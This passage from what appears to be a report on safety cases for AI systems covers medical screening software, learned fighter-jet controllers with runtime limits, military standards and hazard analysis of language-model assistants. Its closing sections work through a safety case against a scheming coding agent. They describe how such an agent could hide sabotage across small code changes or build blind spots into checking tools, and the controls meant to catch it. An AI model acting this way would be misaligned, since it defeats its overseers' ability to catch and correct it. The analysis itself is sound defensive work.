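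| Hazardous situation | Evidence | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| A patient with the disease is told to return in a year | Sensitivity, separately for each level of severity | A lower threshold for referral |
| A patient gets no result and no follow-up | Share of rejected images; observation of what staff do next | Eye drops; a specialist reads the image |
| A patient without the disease is referred | Specificity and the local disease rate | A specialist confirms the disease before treating it |
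| A patient takes a negative result as an all-clear for every eye disease | Other abnormalities among the patients the tool cleared | A clear explanation of what the tool covers |

The situation in the last row could occur with IDx-DR. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared six of them. It was not designed to detect glaucoma, so these six results did not count as errors.

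To estimate a risk, the manufacturer multiplies the probability of the hazardous situation by the probability that it leads to harm. In the example of 10,000 patients, the software misses about ten with vision-threatening disease. If one in ten of those lost some sight before the next screening, the rate of harm would be one per 10,000 screenings. The manufacturer gets the first probability from a trial of sensitivity, but has to get the second from medical knowledge about how the disease develops.

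Annual screening gives the software another chance to find disease it missed, but misses in successive years are not independent. A sign of disease outside the area the camera covers will probably be outside it again next year.

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas aviation guidance sets an acceptable rate of harm. If the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce a risk enough to meet its criteria, it can weigh that risk against the medical benefit. The benefit of IDx-DR depends on what would happen without it. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye examinations. They also cite studies in which ophthalmologists found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by looking into the eye.

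Suppose half of the 10,000 patients would otherwise see an ophthalmologist who finds 73% of cases. Those examinations would identify 730 of the 2,000 people with the disease, compared with 1,744 if the software screened everyone. On these figures the software does far more good than harm, despite its 256 misses. But it would lose its advantage if fewer than about 42% of the patients it refers went to the specialist, and people who skip eye examinations may well skip referrals too. The case for the software is also much weaker in a clinic whose patients already see a good specialist every year.

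### Clinical safety cases in England

Two standards in England divide this work between the supplier and the user. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer of a health IT system keeps a log of hazards and writes a clinical safety case. Under DCB0160, the hospital or practice assesses the risks of using the system locally. Both organisations must appoint a clinical safety officer. Shahidipour points out that a manufacturer has to disclose only the residual risks from its ISO 14971 file, but has to share its DCB0129 safety case with the organisation that deploys the system.

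*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* lists hazard analyses, design specifications, tests and empirical evaluation as possible sources of evidence for a clinical safety case. A manufacturer could use a trial like Abràmoff and colleagues' to support a claim about sensitivity. The hospital would need its own evidence on how many images the software rejects, how its staff handle those patients and what happens when the network fails. The Thai clinics' problems with lighting and slow connections belong in this local assessment.

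The standards cover medical software that forms part of a health IT system, such as a drug-interaction checker in a prescribing system, but not standalone software or software built into a machine. How a hospital installs a retinal screening tool can therefore determine whether it needs a clinical safety case in England.

The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately address the risks of AI, and focus groups asked for stronger monitoring after a system goes into use. Health bodies must "have regard to" the current standards. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to impose a duty to comply, including on IT suppliers. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*, the public consultation ran from 29 June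 to 11 September 2026. The 2018 versions stay in force until NHS England replaces them.

### Updates against tests agreed in advance

IDx locked its software for the trial, but manufacturers want to improve their models after release. If every update needed a new FDA application, manufacturers might leave known weaknesses in place. An update can also make a model worse, which Brant and colleagues give as one reason to keep checking performance in use.

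A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA with its original application for a device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each.

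A plan for an eye-screening tool might allow retraining on pictures from a second camera. It could require the new version to reach a sensitivity of at least 85% on images the developers have never used, without losing specificity or rejecting more images, and require separate results for older patients. A version that failed any of these tests would not be released. As with Waymo's release targets, setting the tests beforehand makes it harder to adjust them to suit the result. The test images also need replacing from time to time, because a team that tries many versions on the same set will eventually find one that passes by luck.

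Such tests are harder to set for software that supports a human reader. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and a newer version was available by the time of the final results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so more of them would go to two readers under MASAI's rule. But the share of interval cancers with the top score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. An update could therefore pass a test based on cancers that radiologists had already found, yet do little to help detect the ones they had missed.

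The FDA published a draft of its guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). The current version dates from August 2025. It contains recommendations, and a manufacturer can still submit a new application for each significant change instead of a plan. Some changes will need a new application even if the manufacturer has a plan (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Letting mammography software clear women without any radiologist would almost certainly require one, because MASAI's results cover only mammograms that at least one radiologist read.

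## A fighter aircraft flown by learned controllers

The crew of a fighter aircraft may have only seconds to correct a bad command. Since December 2022 the US Air Force has let learned controllers fly the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. According to The Air Current, the Air Force Test Pilot School in California has used this aircraft to evaluate flight control systems for more than two decades. The controllers, which their developers call agents, came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and from a parallel Air Force programme.

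ACE developers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

Whether a hard left turn was a good move depends on what happens next, so testers have to judge whole engagements.

### From simulated dogfights to real ones

ACE began in 2019 (DARPA, 2023). In August 2020, the winner of a contest between agents defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Agents first flew the real aircraft in 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). In September 2023, an agent fought a crewed F-16 in the air.

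Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. They began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies involved, describes three stages of testing. Agents first fly in detailed simulations, then run on real aircraft hardware on the ground, and finally fly under supervision. To qualify for flight, an agent had to win more than 90% of its offensive fights and lose fewer than 10% of its defensive ones. An agent could meet both of these tactical thresholds and still fly dangerously close to its opponent, so the company also aimed for almost no safety violations.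 The safety rules required agents to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

Shield AI's agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day. By the rule of three, a million fights without a violation would support the claim that the violation rate is below three in a million, but only in the simulator. The company found that simulation and flight did not match exactly. In early flights, for example, pilots noticed that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance to the target, and engineers built that limit into the training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately.

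Twenty-one flights are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if no failures had occurred, the rule of three would only support a rate below about one failure in seven flights. The flights also tested more than one version of the flight control software, which the team sometimes revised within a day, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

The test conditions were also narrow. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot, notes that VISTA's tests did not include real sensors, uncooperative opponents or contested environments. The Air Force has since begun testing with real sensors. In 2026, agents made 27 intercepts over eight flights using live data from an infrared sensor, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). With a real sensor, the safety analysis also has to cover what an agent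 does when the sensor loses the target or reports it in the wrong place.

### Two hundred limits and a safety pilot

The Air Force could fly these agents because it did not rely on them for safety. The X-62A has a protection system that dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The pilots on board can also disengage the agent.

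The Air Force left the safety trips unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every flight test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying, even though he called the agents "completely unproven robots".

With this design, the safety case needs to show that the limits and the pilot catch an agent's dangerous commands in time, not that such commands are rare. The hybrid design for ACAS Xu relies on its stored table in a similar way, but nobody can list a fighter agent's errors before take-off. The design also suits rapid development because evidence about an unchanged safety system can accumulate for decades, even though a test of one version of an agent provides limited evidence about the next.

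A simple calculation shows how much of the burden moves. Suppose an agent gives a dangerous command once every ten flight hours, the limits fail to stop one such command in 1,000, and the pilot fails to recover from one in ten of those:

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ crashes per flight hour

Testers would need about 300,000 hours without a crash to support that rate through flight testing alone. They need about 3,000 successful interventions to support the figure for the limits, and they can provoke several in one flight. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A faulty altimeter could cause the agent, the limits and the pilot to fail at the same time.

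### Pilots who tried to break the limits

In September 2024, test pilots flew the X-62A with a newer kind of protection and deliberately tried to defeat it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe the system, which they call Guardrails. A safety trip takes control away all at once, whereas Guardrails gradually mixes the pilot's commands with safe ones. It repeats three steps throughout the flight:

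1. Predict the path the aircraft would follow if it now began a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of up to 180 degrees.
2. Find the smallest margin, h, between that path and any limit, and check that the aircraft can complete the turn.
3. Combine the two commands according to that margin.

Command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β determines how sharply the backup command takes over as the margin shrinks. If β is 1, the backup command has a weight of 5% at a margin of 3, about 50% at a margin of 0.7, and 100% when no margin is left. Singletary and colleagues prove that the aircraft will stay within its limits whatever the pilot commands, if it behaves like the mathematical model and starts where the backup turn would keep it within them. The proof does not cover an aircraft still inside the limits but already too close to a boundary to turn away.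 The proof would also hold for a learned agent, so testers would not have to predict what the agent will do.

The limits affect one another. In a level turn, the load on the aircraft is 1/cos(bank angle), so a bank of 75 degrees produces 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit in the tests. At 200 metres per second, a turn at that angle has a radius of about 1.1 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary must therefore start turning at least that far away, and a lower load limit would require it to start earlier.

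The team completed 14 test points in five flights. Pilots pulled hard on the stick, tried to fly through a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet, and rolled towards a virtual boundary on the map. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary every time. It exceeded the load limit by fractions of a g because its response to commands was more complicated than in the model.

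That overshoot was harmless because an F-16 can withstand about 9 g, and a small safety margin would prevent it. But it shows that the proof holds for the model and only approximately for the aircraft. The model also ignores wind and treats the aircraft as a single point. During some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits guarded against. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wing and the airflow.

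If each test point counts as one trial, 14 successes show only that the failure rate is probably below about one in five. Simulation can add many more trials, but they would depend on a similar model of the aircraft. The commands in these tests also came from people, and an agent might change its commands faster than a person can or approach several limits at once in a way no test pilot would try.

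Guardrails does not yet keep the aircraft away from other aircraft, which matters most in a dogfight. This is harder than enforcing an altitude floor because the system must track the other aircraft and predict where it may go next. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) added such protection to a controller trained with reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The Air Force Test Center reports further X-62A tests of safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users.

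### Whether a pilot can take over in time

No safety pilot had to disengage an agent during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the agents, but it provides no evidence of how well a takeover would work.

A safety pilot may have very little time to intervene. If two aircraft 2,000 feet apart are closing head-on at 1,200 miles per hour, they will breach the 1,000-foot separation rule in about 0.6 seconds and collide in 1.1. At that speed, they would close a mile in the three seconds Pai allowed pilots to react to a sign while taxiing. The safety pilot therefore cannot wait for a breach and has to judge early whether the agent's path is safe.

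Taking over after a safety trip can also be confusing. Gray says that "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly get better. A test pilot who knows the system can wait for it to stabilise the aircraft, but a less experienced pilot might react too soon and make things worse.

Testers could measure takeovers by feeding in wrong commands at a safe altitude, when the pilot does not expect them, and recording the reaction time and the height lost. They would also need to test what happens when the pilot commands a turn one way and the limits trigger a turn the other way. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies a hazard analysis method suited to such conflicts, because it covers unsafe interactions as well as broken parts.

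The results would depend on who is in the cockpit. Test pilots on a short, demanding flight are likely to stay alert, but operators can lose attention on long, uneventful trips, as Uber's operator did in Tempe. The question is becoming more practical. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown an F-16 from VENOM, a second group of test aircraft. These are standard fleet aircraft with an added kit that includes a switch for changing between human and AI control. The X-62A's safety record would not automatically apply to them, so testers need separate evidence for their limits and their switch.

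### With nobody on board

Without the pilot, the calculation has two protections instead of three, and the crash rate rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. Returning to 10⁻⁵ would require the limits to fail only once in 10,000 dangerous commands. Supporting that figure would take about 30,000 successful interventions instead of 3,000.

Uncrewed combat aircraft are already flying, but not in dogfights. The Aviationist (2026) describes a video of Anduril's YFQ-44A flying with an inert air-to-air missile while staff in a control room gave it tasks. Its planned functions include taxiing, taking off, patrolling between preset waypoints and landing by itself. Such flights provide evidence about those tasks and carrying a weapon, but little about how a learned controller would behave in close combat.

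An operator on the ground can still intervene, but only through a radio link that can be slow, fail or be jammed by an enemy. The safety case therefore has to treat loss of the link as a hazard and show what the aircraft will do when it happens. The operator also cannot feel the aircraft's motion or look out of the window, and so depends on the same sensors as the software.

Some limits would also need to change. The 4 g limit in the Guardrails tests was there to protect the pilot, so an uncrewed aircraft could turn as tightly as its structure allows. In combat, a safety limit may even contribute to the loss of an aircraft, for example if an altitude floor that makes sense in training stops an agent from diving to escape a missile.

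*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that military test safety policies account for the different risk to human life in uncrewed systems. Testers could then try manoeuvres too dangerous to attempt with a pilot aboard, and learn more about where the limits fail. But people on the ground and in nearby aircraft would still be at risk, so whether testers can risk a crash depends on where the aircraft flies.

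### How severity and control determine the work

The US military's general standard for system safety, *MIL-STD-882E*, grades each hazard by the worst harm it could cause. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability, do irreversible environmental damage or cost at least $10 million. Losing an uncrewed aircraft worth that much is therefore catastrophic even if nobody is hurt. The lower grades, in descending order of severity, are critical, marginal and negligible.

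For hardware, analysts combine severity with the probability of a mishap. For software, they combine it with the degree of control the software has. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the standard, sets out five categories of control. Each combination of category and severity gives a criticality index, with 1 the most demanding:

| Category of control | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
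|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no assured way to detect a danger and intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with redundant protections | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
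| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on the information to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls safety-related hardware nor supplies safety-related information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigour, meaning how deeply engineers must analyse and test the software. At index 1, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software's safety in depth. At index 2 they no longer have to analyse the code, and at index 3 they no longer have to analyse the design either. At index 4 they need only do safety-specific testing, and at index 5 they need only confirm that the software has no effect on safety.

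A fighter flying into the ground is a catastrophic hazard. For this hazard, an agent belongs in category 1 and has an index of 1 if it flies an uncrewed aircraft without independent limits. It belongs in category 3 and has an index of 2 if it only proposes manoeuvres, a pilot must accept each one, and redundant systems protect against hitting the ground. At an index of 2, the engineers no longer have to analyse the agent's code.

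The X-62A falls between these two cases. Its agents control the aircraft without asking for approval, but the safety trips and the pilot can intervene, which fits category 2. For a catastrophic hazard the index is still 1, so the safety pilot lowers the risk of a crash but does not reduce the analysis the standard requires for the agent. For a critical hazard, the same protections would change the index from 1 to 2, reducing the required analysis.

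Analysing the code of a neural network reveals little, because the network's behaviour depends mainly on its learned parameters. If engineers cannot complete the tasks for index 1, the standard treats the software's contribution to the risk as high. A designated authority must then accept that risk before anyone is exposed to it, and a representative of the users must agree.

The limits need rigorous work too, because the standard also classes an item as safety-critical if its purpose is to mitigate a catastrophic hazard. That work is easier for the limits than for the agent, since engineers can write the limits as ordinary software with a specification. The standard ranks engineered protections above training and procedures, and advises against relying on training and procedures alone for catastrophic hazards. This supports giving the X-62A automatic limits in addition to a pilot who knows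 when to take over.

The standard also matters for armed aircraft because the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers of autonomous weapons to follow it for system safety.

### No new edition yet

*Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) reports that MIL-STD-882E, which dates from 2012, has no specific guidance on machine learning. It also describes a draft of a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, that an Air Force command prepared in January 2021. The draft's cover letter called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft included some safety tasks for contractors, but its drafters were still working on a separate criticality matrix and index for AI.

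The Pentagon then set up a working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that technical staff had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, but that the department had not yet decided to publish a new edition. In mid-2026 a standards catalogue still listed the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the current version. DeLuca and Vega link that change to the department's plan for reducing civilian harm rather than to machine learning.

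### What US guidance requires of testers

Military testing has two main parts. Developmental testers work with the engineers building a system, and operational testers judge whether the finished system works in realistic military use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

The manual requires an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no examples with their own data. The set must represent operations and include unfamiliar cases, to show how the system performs when conditions change. Testers must evaluate the model together with the rest of the system, on the hardware planned for operations, and examine the consequences of the model's errors. After release, they must help detect changes in the data and support ways to disengage the system or return to an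 earlier version.

Under several of the requirements, testers must evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected operating range, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. A test of takeovers on the X-62A would provide this kind of evidence.

But the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, which leaves a gap for fighter agents. The exclusion is understandable because many of the manual's methods, such as separate data sets and measures of precision and recall, rely on each input having a correct answer. The department says it will update the manual when test procedures for reinforcement learning and generative AI mature.

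The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because a small change in the input can change the output and frequent updates make it hard to generalise from earlier tests. It therefore recommends involving testers from the start of development and supplementing physical tests with mathematical proof. Testers should also help make requirements testable and inform decisions about how people will use the system. For a fighter, testers might show that pilots cannot take over within a second, and do so early enough for engineers to change the minimum separation.

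The guidebook lists reinforcement learning as one of the main types of machine learning but leaves fuller treatment to a later edition. Until then, teams that train fighter agents have to work out much of their test method themselves.

### Too few test aircraft and shared simulators

InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports that the Air Force received more than 30 proposals for flights on the X-62A, when it had planned to choose three research scenarios for the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years. Colonel Maryann Karlen, who heads the Test Pilot School, took the response as proof of demand for such aircraft.

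Critics also see a shortage of good simulators. CNAS recommends that the department give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that they do not each have to build their own. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* criticizes the preparations for VISTA flights as inflexible, because they gave teams a fixed task, fixed inputs and outputs, and a fixed training method. The paper introduces Tunnel, a simulator that researchers can modify more easily.

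The Air Force and DARPA are responding with more aircraft. The X-62A is being upgraded, and Air Force Materiel Command describes it as a place for early experiments that complements VENOM's tests in operational settings. DARPA plans to use the VENOM aircraft to test several agents at once in combat beyond visual range, but its programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, says "many hard questions remain" about the agents' performance and trustworthiness.

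The extra aircraft should shorten the wait for flights and help engineers find errors in their simulators. Engineers will still need the simulators, because no fleet could fly the millions of engagements a day that Shield AI ran on computers. If each company keeps using its own simulator, testers will have to validate each one against flight data before they can compare the agents' safety records.

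## Assistants and agents built on language models

A language model is a neural network that generates text, and developers can build very different systems around the same model. An assistant answers questions and leaves people to decide what to do with the answers, while a coding agent writes software changes and submits them itself. US defence offices increasingly use generative AI, but the Pentagon's manual for operational testing does not yet cover it.

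Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, show how defence testers could examine an assistant. They did the work for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): when someone asks a question, it searches a store of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The imagined user is a business analyst, who stands in for an intelligence analyst. This user looks for trends in competitors' activity and answers urgent questions from senior leaders.

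### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Charnetzki and Pomales look for hazards with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that grew out of the work of MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work as specified. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements, so the software treated them as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

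STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A control action is a command or decision through which one part of the system directs another, and people count as parts. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, lists four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs each part and what feedback comes back.
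3. Identify the control actions that would be unsafe.
4. Work out the scenarios in which they could happen.

An earlier presentation by Thomas (2013) gives four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Applied to an analyst who checks and corrects the assistant's answers, they might look like this:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The analyst passes on a wrong answer without checking it |
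| Harmful when taken | The analyst "corrects" an answer that was right |
| Too early or too late | The analyst checks the answer after the leaders have acted on it |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The analyst checks the first source and ignores the other four |

Thomas adds that accidents often happen when a controller has a wrong picture of the process. For example, the analyst may assume that an answer reflects this month's reports when the search found only last year's. The leaders then get bad advice, even though the search worked, the model summarised the passages accurately, and the analyst read the answer correctly.

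A fault tree could include this event only if someone had thought of it and could give it a probability. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail in the random way that such probabilities require. They report that in all the comparisons made so far, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found and many more, though this is the inventors' own account of their method. STPA does not produce a failure rate, so testers still need another way to decide how many wrong answers are too many.

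*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that developers of machine-learning products seldom use such methods. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) argue that most analyses of AI examine the data or the model in isolation and overlook hazards that arise when components interact.

### From a wrong answer to a test

Charnetzki and Pomales reduce the hazards of document assistants to six scenarios. AI specialists rate how likely each is for technical reasons, and users rate how much it would damage their work. In the business example, the ratings are:

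| Scenario | Technical risk | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| A poor answer goes undetected | High | High |
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate |
| The user relies on the tool too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate |
| The user cannot correct a poor answer | Low | High |
| Someone uses the tool for an unauthorised task | Low | Moderate |
| A harmless question produces unacceptable content | Low | Low |

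An undetected poor answer is the only scenario with two high ratings, so it should get the most testing. Charnetzki and Pomales propose tests at four levels. Testers can consult published benchmarks for the language model alone. For the search and writing components, they measure whether the search found the right passages and whether the answer is faithful to them. They score the tool's answers for correctness and relevance, and test whether users notice the poor ones.

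The hazard requires a wrong answer and a user who acts on it, so only the test with users covers both. Suppose the tool answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, and users catch 40 of the errors and act on the other 10. An improved model gets 20 wrong, but users have come to trust it and catch 8. They now act on 12 wrong answers, even though the tool's accuracy has risen from 95% to 98%.

Testers could measure how often users catch errors by planting wrong answers. If the tool errs on 2% of questions and the target is at most one undetected error per 1,000 questions, users can miss at most one error in 20. By the rule of three, 60 planted errors with no misses would support that figure. Testing the same target without planted errors would take about 3,000 ordinary questions. The planted errors would have to be as plausible as the tool's own, and users who know they are being tested may check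 more carefully than usual.

The MITRE work provides a method but not yet a safety analysis of a real tool. Its ratings are expert judgements about a fictional workplace, and nobody has set a target or reported test results. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) used STPA to study language models in safety-critical engineering. They propose validation practices and training for engineers but say that these, too, still need to be tested by others.

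### Questions nobody listed in advance

Unlike the runway-sign network, most language models produce partly random answers, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Pai's formula for the probability of failure still works if w(x) is the probability of a wrong answer to input x, rather than either 0 or 1. Testers then have to repeat each question, because an assistant that gets a question wrong one time in ten will pass a single test of it nine times out of ten. Asking 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 answers but still covers only 100 questions.

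The formula also needs an operational profile, but there is no agreed profile for an assistant that accepts any question. A list of planned uses will not supply one because users can type whatever they like. A team could collect real questions during a trial, but people may ask harder ones as they get used to the tool. A profile for an agent is even harder to define because, like a flight controller, an agent changes its own later inputs.

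In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, Schulker (2024) considered an assistant for military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. He found plenty of benchmarks and general advice, but no guide to which of them mattered for safety in that use. He proposes starting from a possible loss, identifying the hazardous states that could lead to it, and then setting constraints on the behaviour that would produce those states. A benchmark is useful when it measures whether the system meets one of those constraints.

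The organisation may not control the model either. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that suppliers can update a model without the knowledge of the companies that build on it. The organisation's test results would then apply only to an earlier version.

### A coding agent at a robot company

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a safety case for a coding agent at a fictional company, RobotCorp. The company's robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories, and its chief executive wants an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to speed up software development.

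The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss of over $10 million, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. The team divides the allowance by cause:

| Cause | Highest probability | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
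| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Developed in detail for product code |

An agent that covertly pursued its own aims could cause harm through the robots' code or through the company's systems, such as its finances. The division of the 1 in 40,000 allowance between these two routes is unfinished, because the claim for the robots' code uses all of it and leaves nothing for the company's systems.

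Testers could not confirm the top claim by waiting for accidents, because the rule of three would require 30,000 three-month periods without harm, or 7,500 years of use. The case therefore has to rest on protections that testers can examine separately. For product code, it has three branches: the agent lacks the ability to sabotage the code, physical limits on the robot prevent harm from bad code, and oversight catches bad code before it enters the product.

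The physical limits are the most familiar of these. They would cap the robot's output whatever its software commands, keep the agent from changing safety-critical settings, and monitor the robot independently. They would protect less against financial harm, because a fault that repeatedly stopped a customer's production line could cost more than $10 million without any robot exceeding its limits.

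### Five controls and their doubts

The oversight branch does not assume that a human reviewer can outsmart the agent. It assumes an opponent that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread a harmful change over many small submissions. The opponent cannot alter the checking tools or the records. Against it, the team proposes five controls, and records the evidence each needs and a doubt about each:

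| Control | Evidence to gather | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The system blocks any change that does not match an approved requirement | How often unapproved changes get through | The requirements may be wrong or incomplete |
| Several different tools check the code where the agent cannot interfere | Whether the tools miss the same faults | Tools chosen for their diversity may share blind spots |
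| An analysis examines all the agent's changes together | Detection of planted faults spread over two to five submissions | No established practice exists for setting a target |
| Two people review safety-relevant changes, at first without the agent's explanation | Catch rates of reviewers with and without the explanation | A well-hidden fault can get past both |
| Confirmed scheming suspends the agent and removes its code | Drills that time the response and check that it removes everything | Code caught late stays in the product build until then |

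Together, these controls must catch a minimum share of harmful changes, E, which the team has not yet set. To estimate E roughly, suppose the agent attempts one harmful change in three months, and the physical limits stop 99 of every 100 that reach a robot. To keep the probability of harm below 1 in 40,000, oversight could miss at most one harmful change in 400. To show this, testers would need to plant about 1,200 harmful changes, and oversight would have to catch them all. If the agent made ten attempts, testers would need to plant about 12,000.

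Testing with planted changes is feasible, whereas waiting 7,500 years is not. But the planted changes must resemble what a scheming model would write, and nobody has an operational profile for sabotage. Failures of the oversight and the physical limits must also be independent. The agent could undermine this independence if it helped write the checking tools, because it could introduce the same blind spot into several of them. The team therefore doesn't count any tool the agent worked on as a diverse tool, and gives no weight to tests the agent wrote unless someone independently confirms them.

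The case applies to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If RobotCorp changes any of these, the agent must pass the tests again before it can add code to the product. Until then, it may still propose code.

### Why the case supports more funding

RobotCorp's chief executive wanted to use Gemini throughout the company. The team could not justify that, so it narrowed the use to product developers and then postponed the decision on deployment to a later review. The head of product development would now decide only whether to pay for building the controls and gathering the evidence.

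The reason for the change is in the evidence column, where every item for the five controls is still "to be gathered". The case shows what RobotCorp would have to demonstrate, but does not yet demonstrate any of it. Spending more on a project is also easier to reverse than shipping robots with hidden faults.

In the team's main table of doubts, 11 of the 18 entries concern the claim that the agent is incapable of scheming. Some of the other seven are also serious: an AI might act faster than oversight can respond, nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target from anything, and using the agent may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. The team thinks more evidence cannot resolve the last of these.

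Even the funding decision lacks some support because, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, nobody compared the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity or asked how much work false alarms would interrupt. If the controls cost more than the agent saves, RobotCorp should stop, even if the safety argument eventually becomes a good one.

The split between human malice and scheming may also hide hazards. When the team compared its case with British guidance on insider threats, it noticed that it had not considered an agent manipulating employees or helping a malicious outsider gain access. The case assigns a harm with several causes to the dominant one, but the team has not tested this rule on such harms. STPA could help with these gaps. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to another published argument for controlling an AI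 agent and found causes that a less structured analysis might miss.

### Arguing that a model lacks an ability

The branch about the agent's abilities comes from Google DeepMind's scheming case, whose outside review Barrett led. In this kind of inability argument, the developer reasons that a particular harm would require certain abilities, then tests the model and concludes that it lacks them. In DeepMind's case, the model would need stealth at the level of the most capable people and a basic awareness of its own situation, including how people oversee it.

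If both parts hold, this argument is very useful, because a model that cannot do something harmful cannot do it at any customer's site, whatever its aims, and the customer needs no special controls. But although one success in a test shows that the model has an ability, a failure may only mean that the testers did not bring it out.

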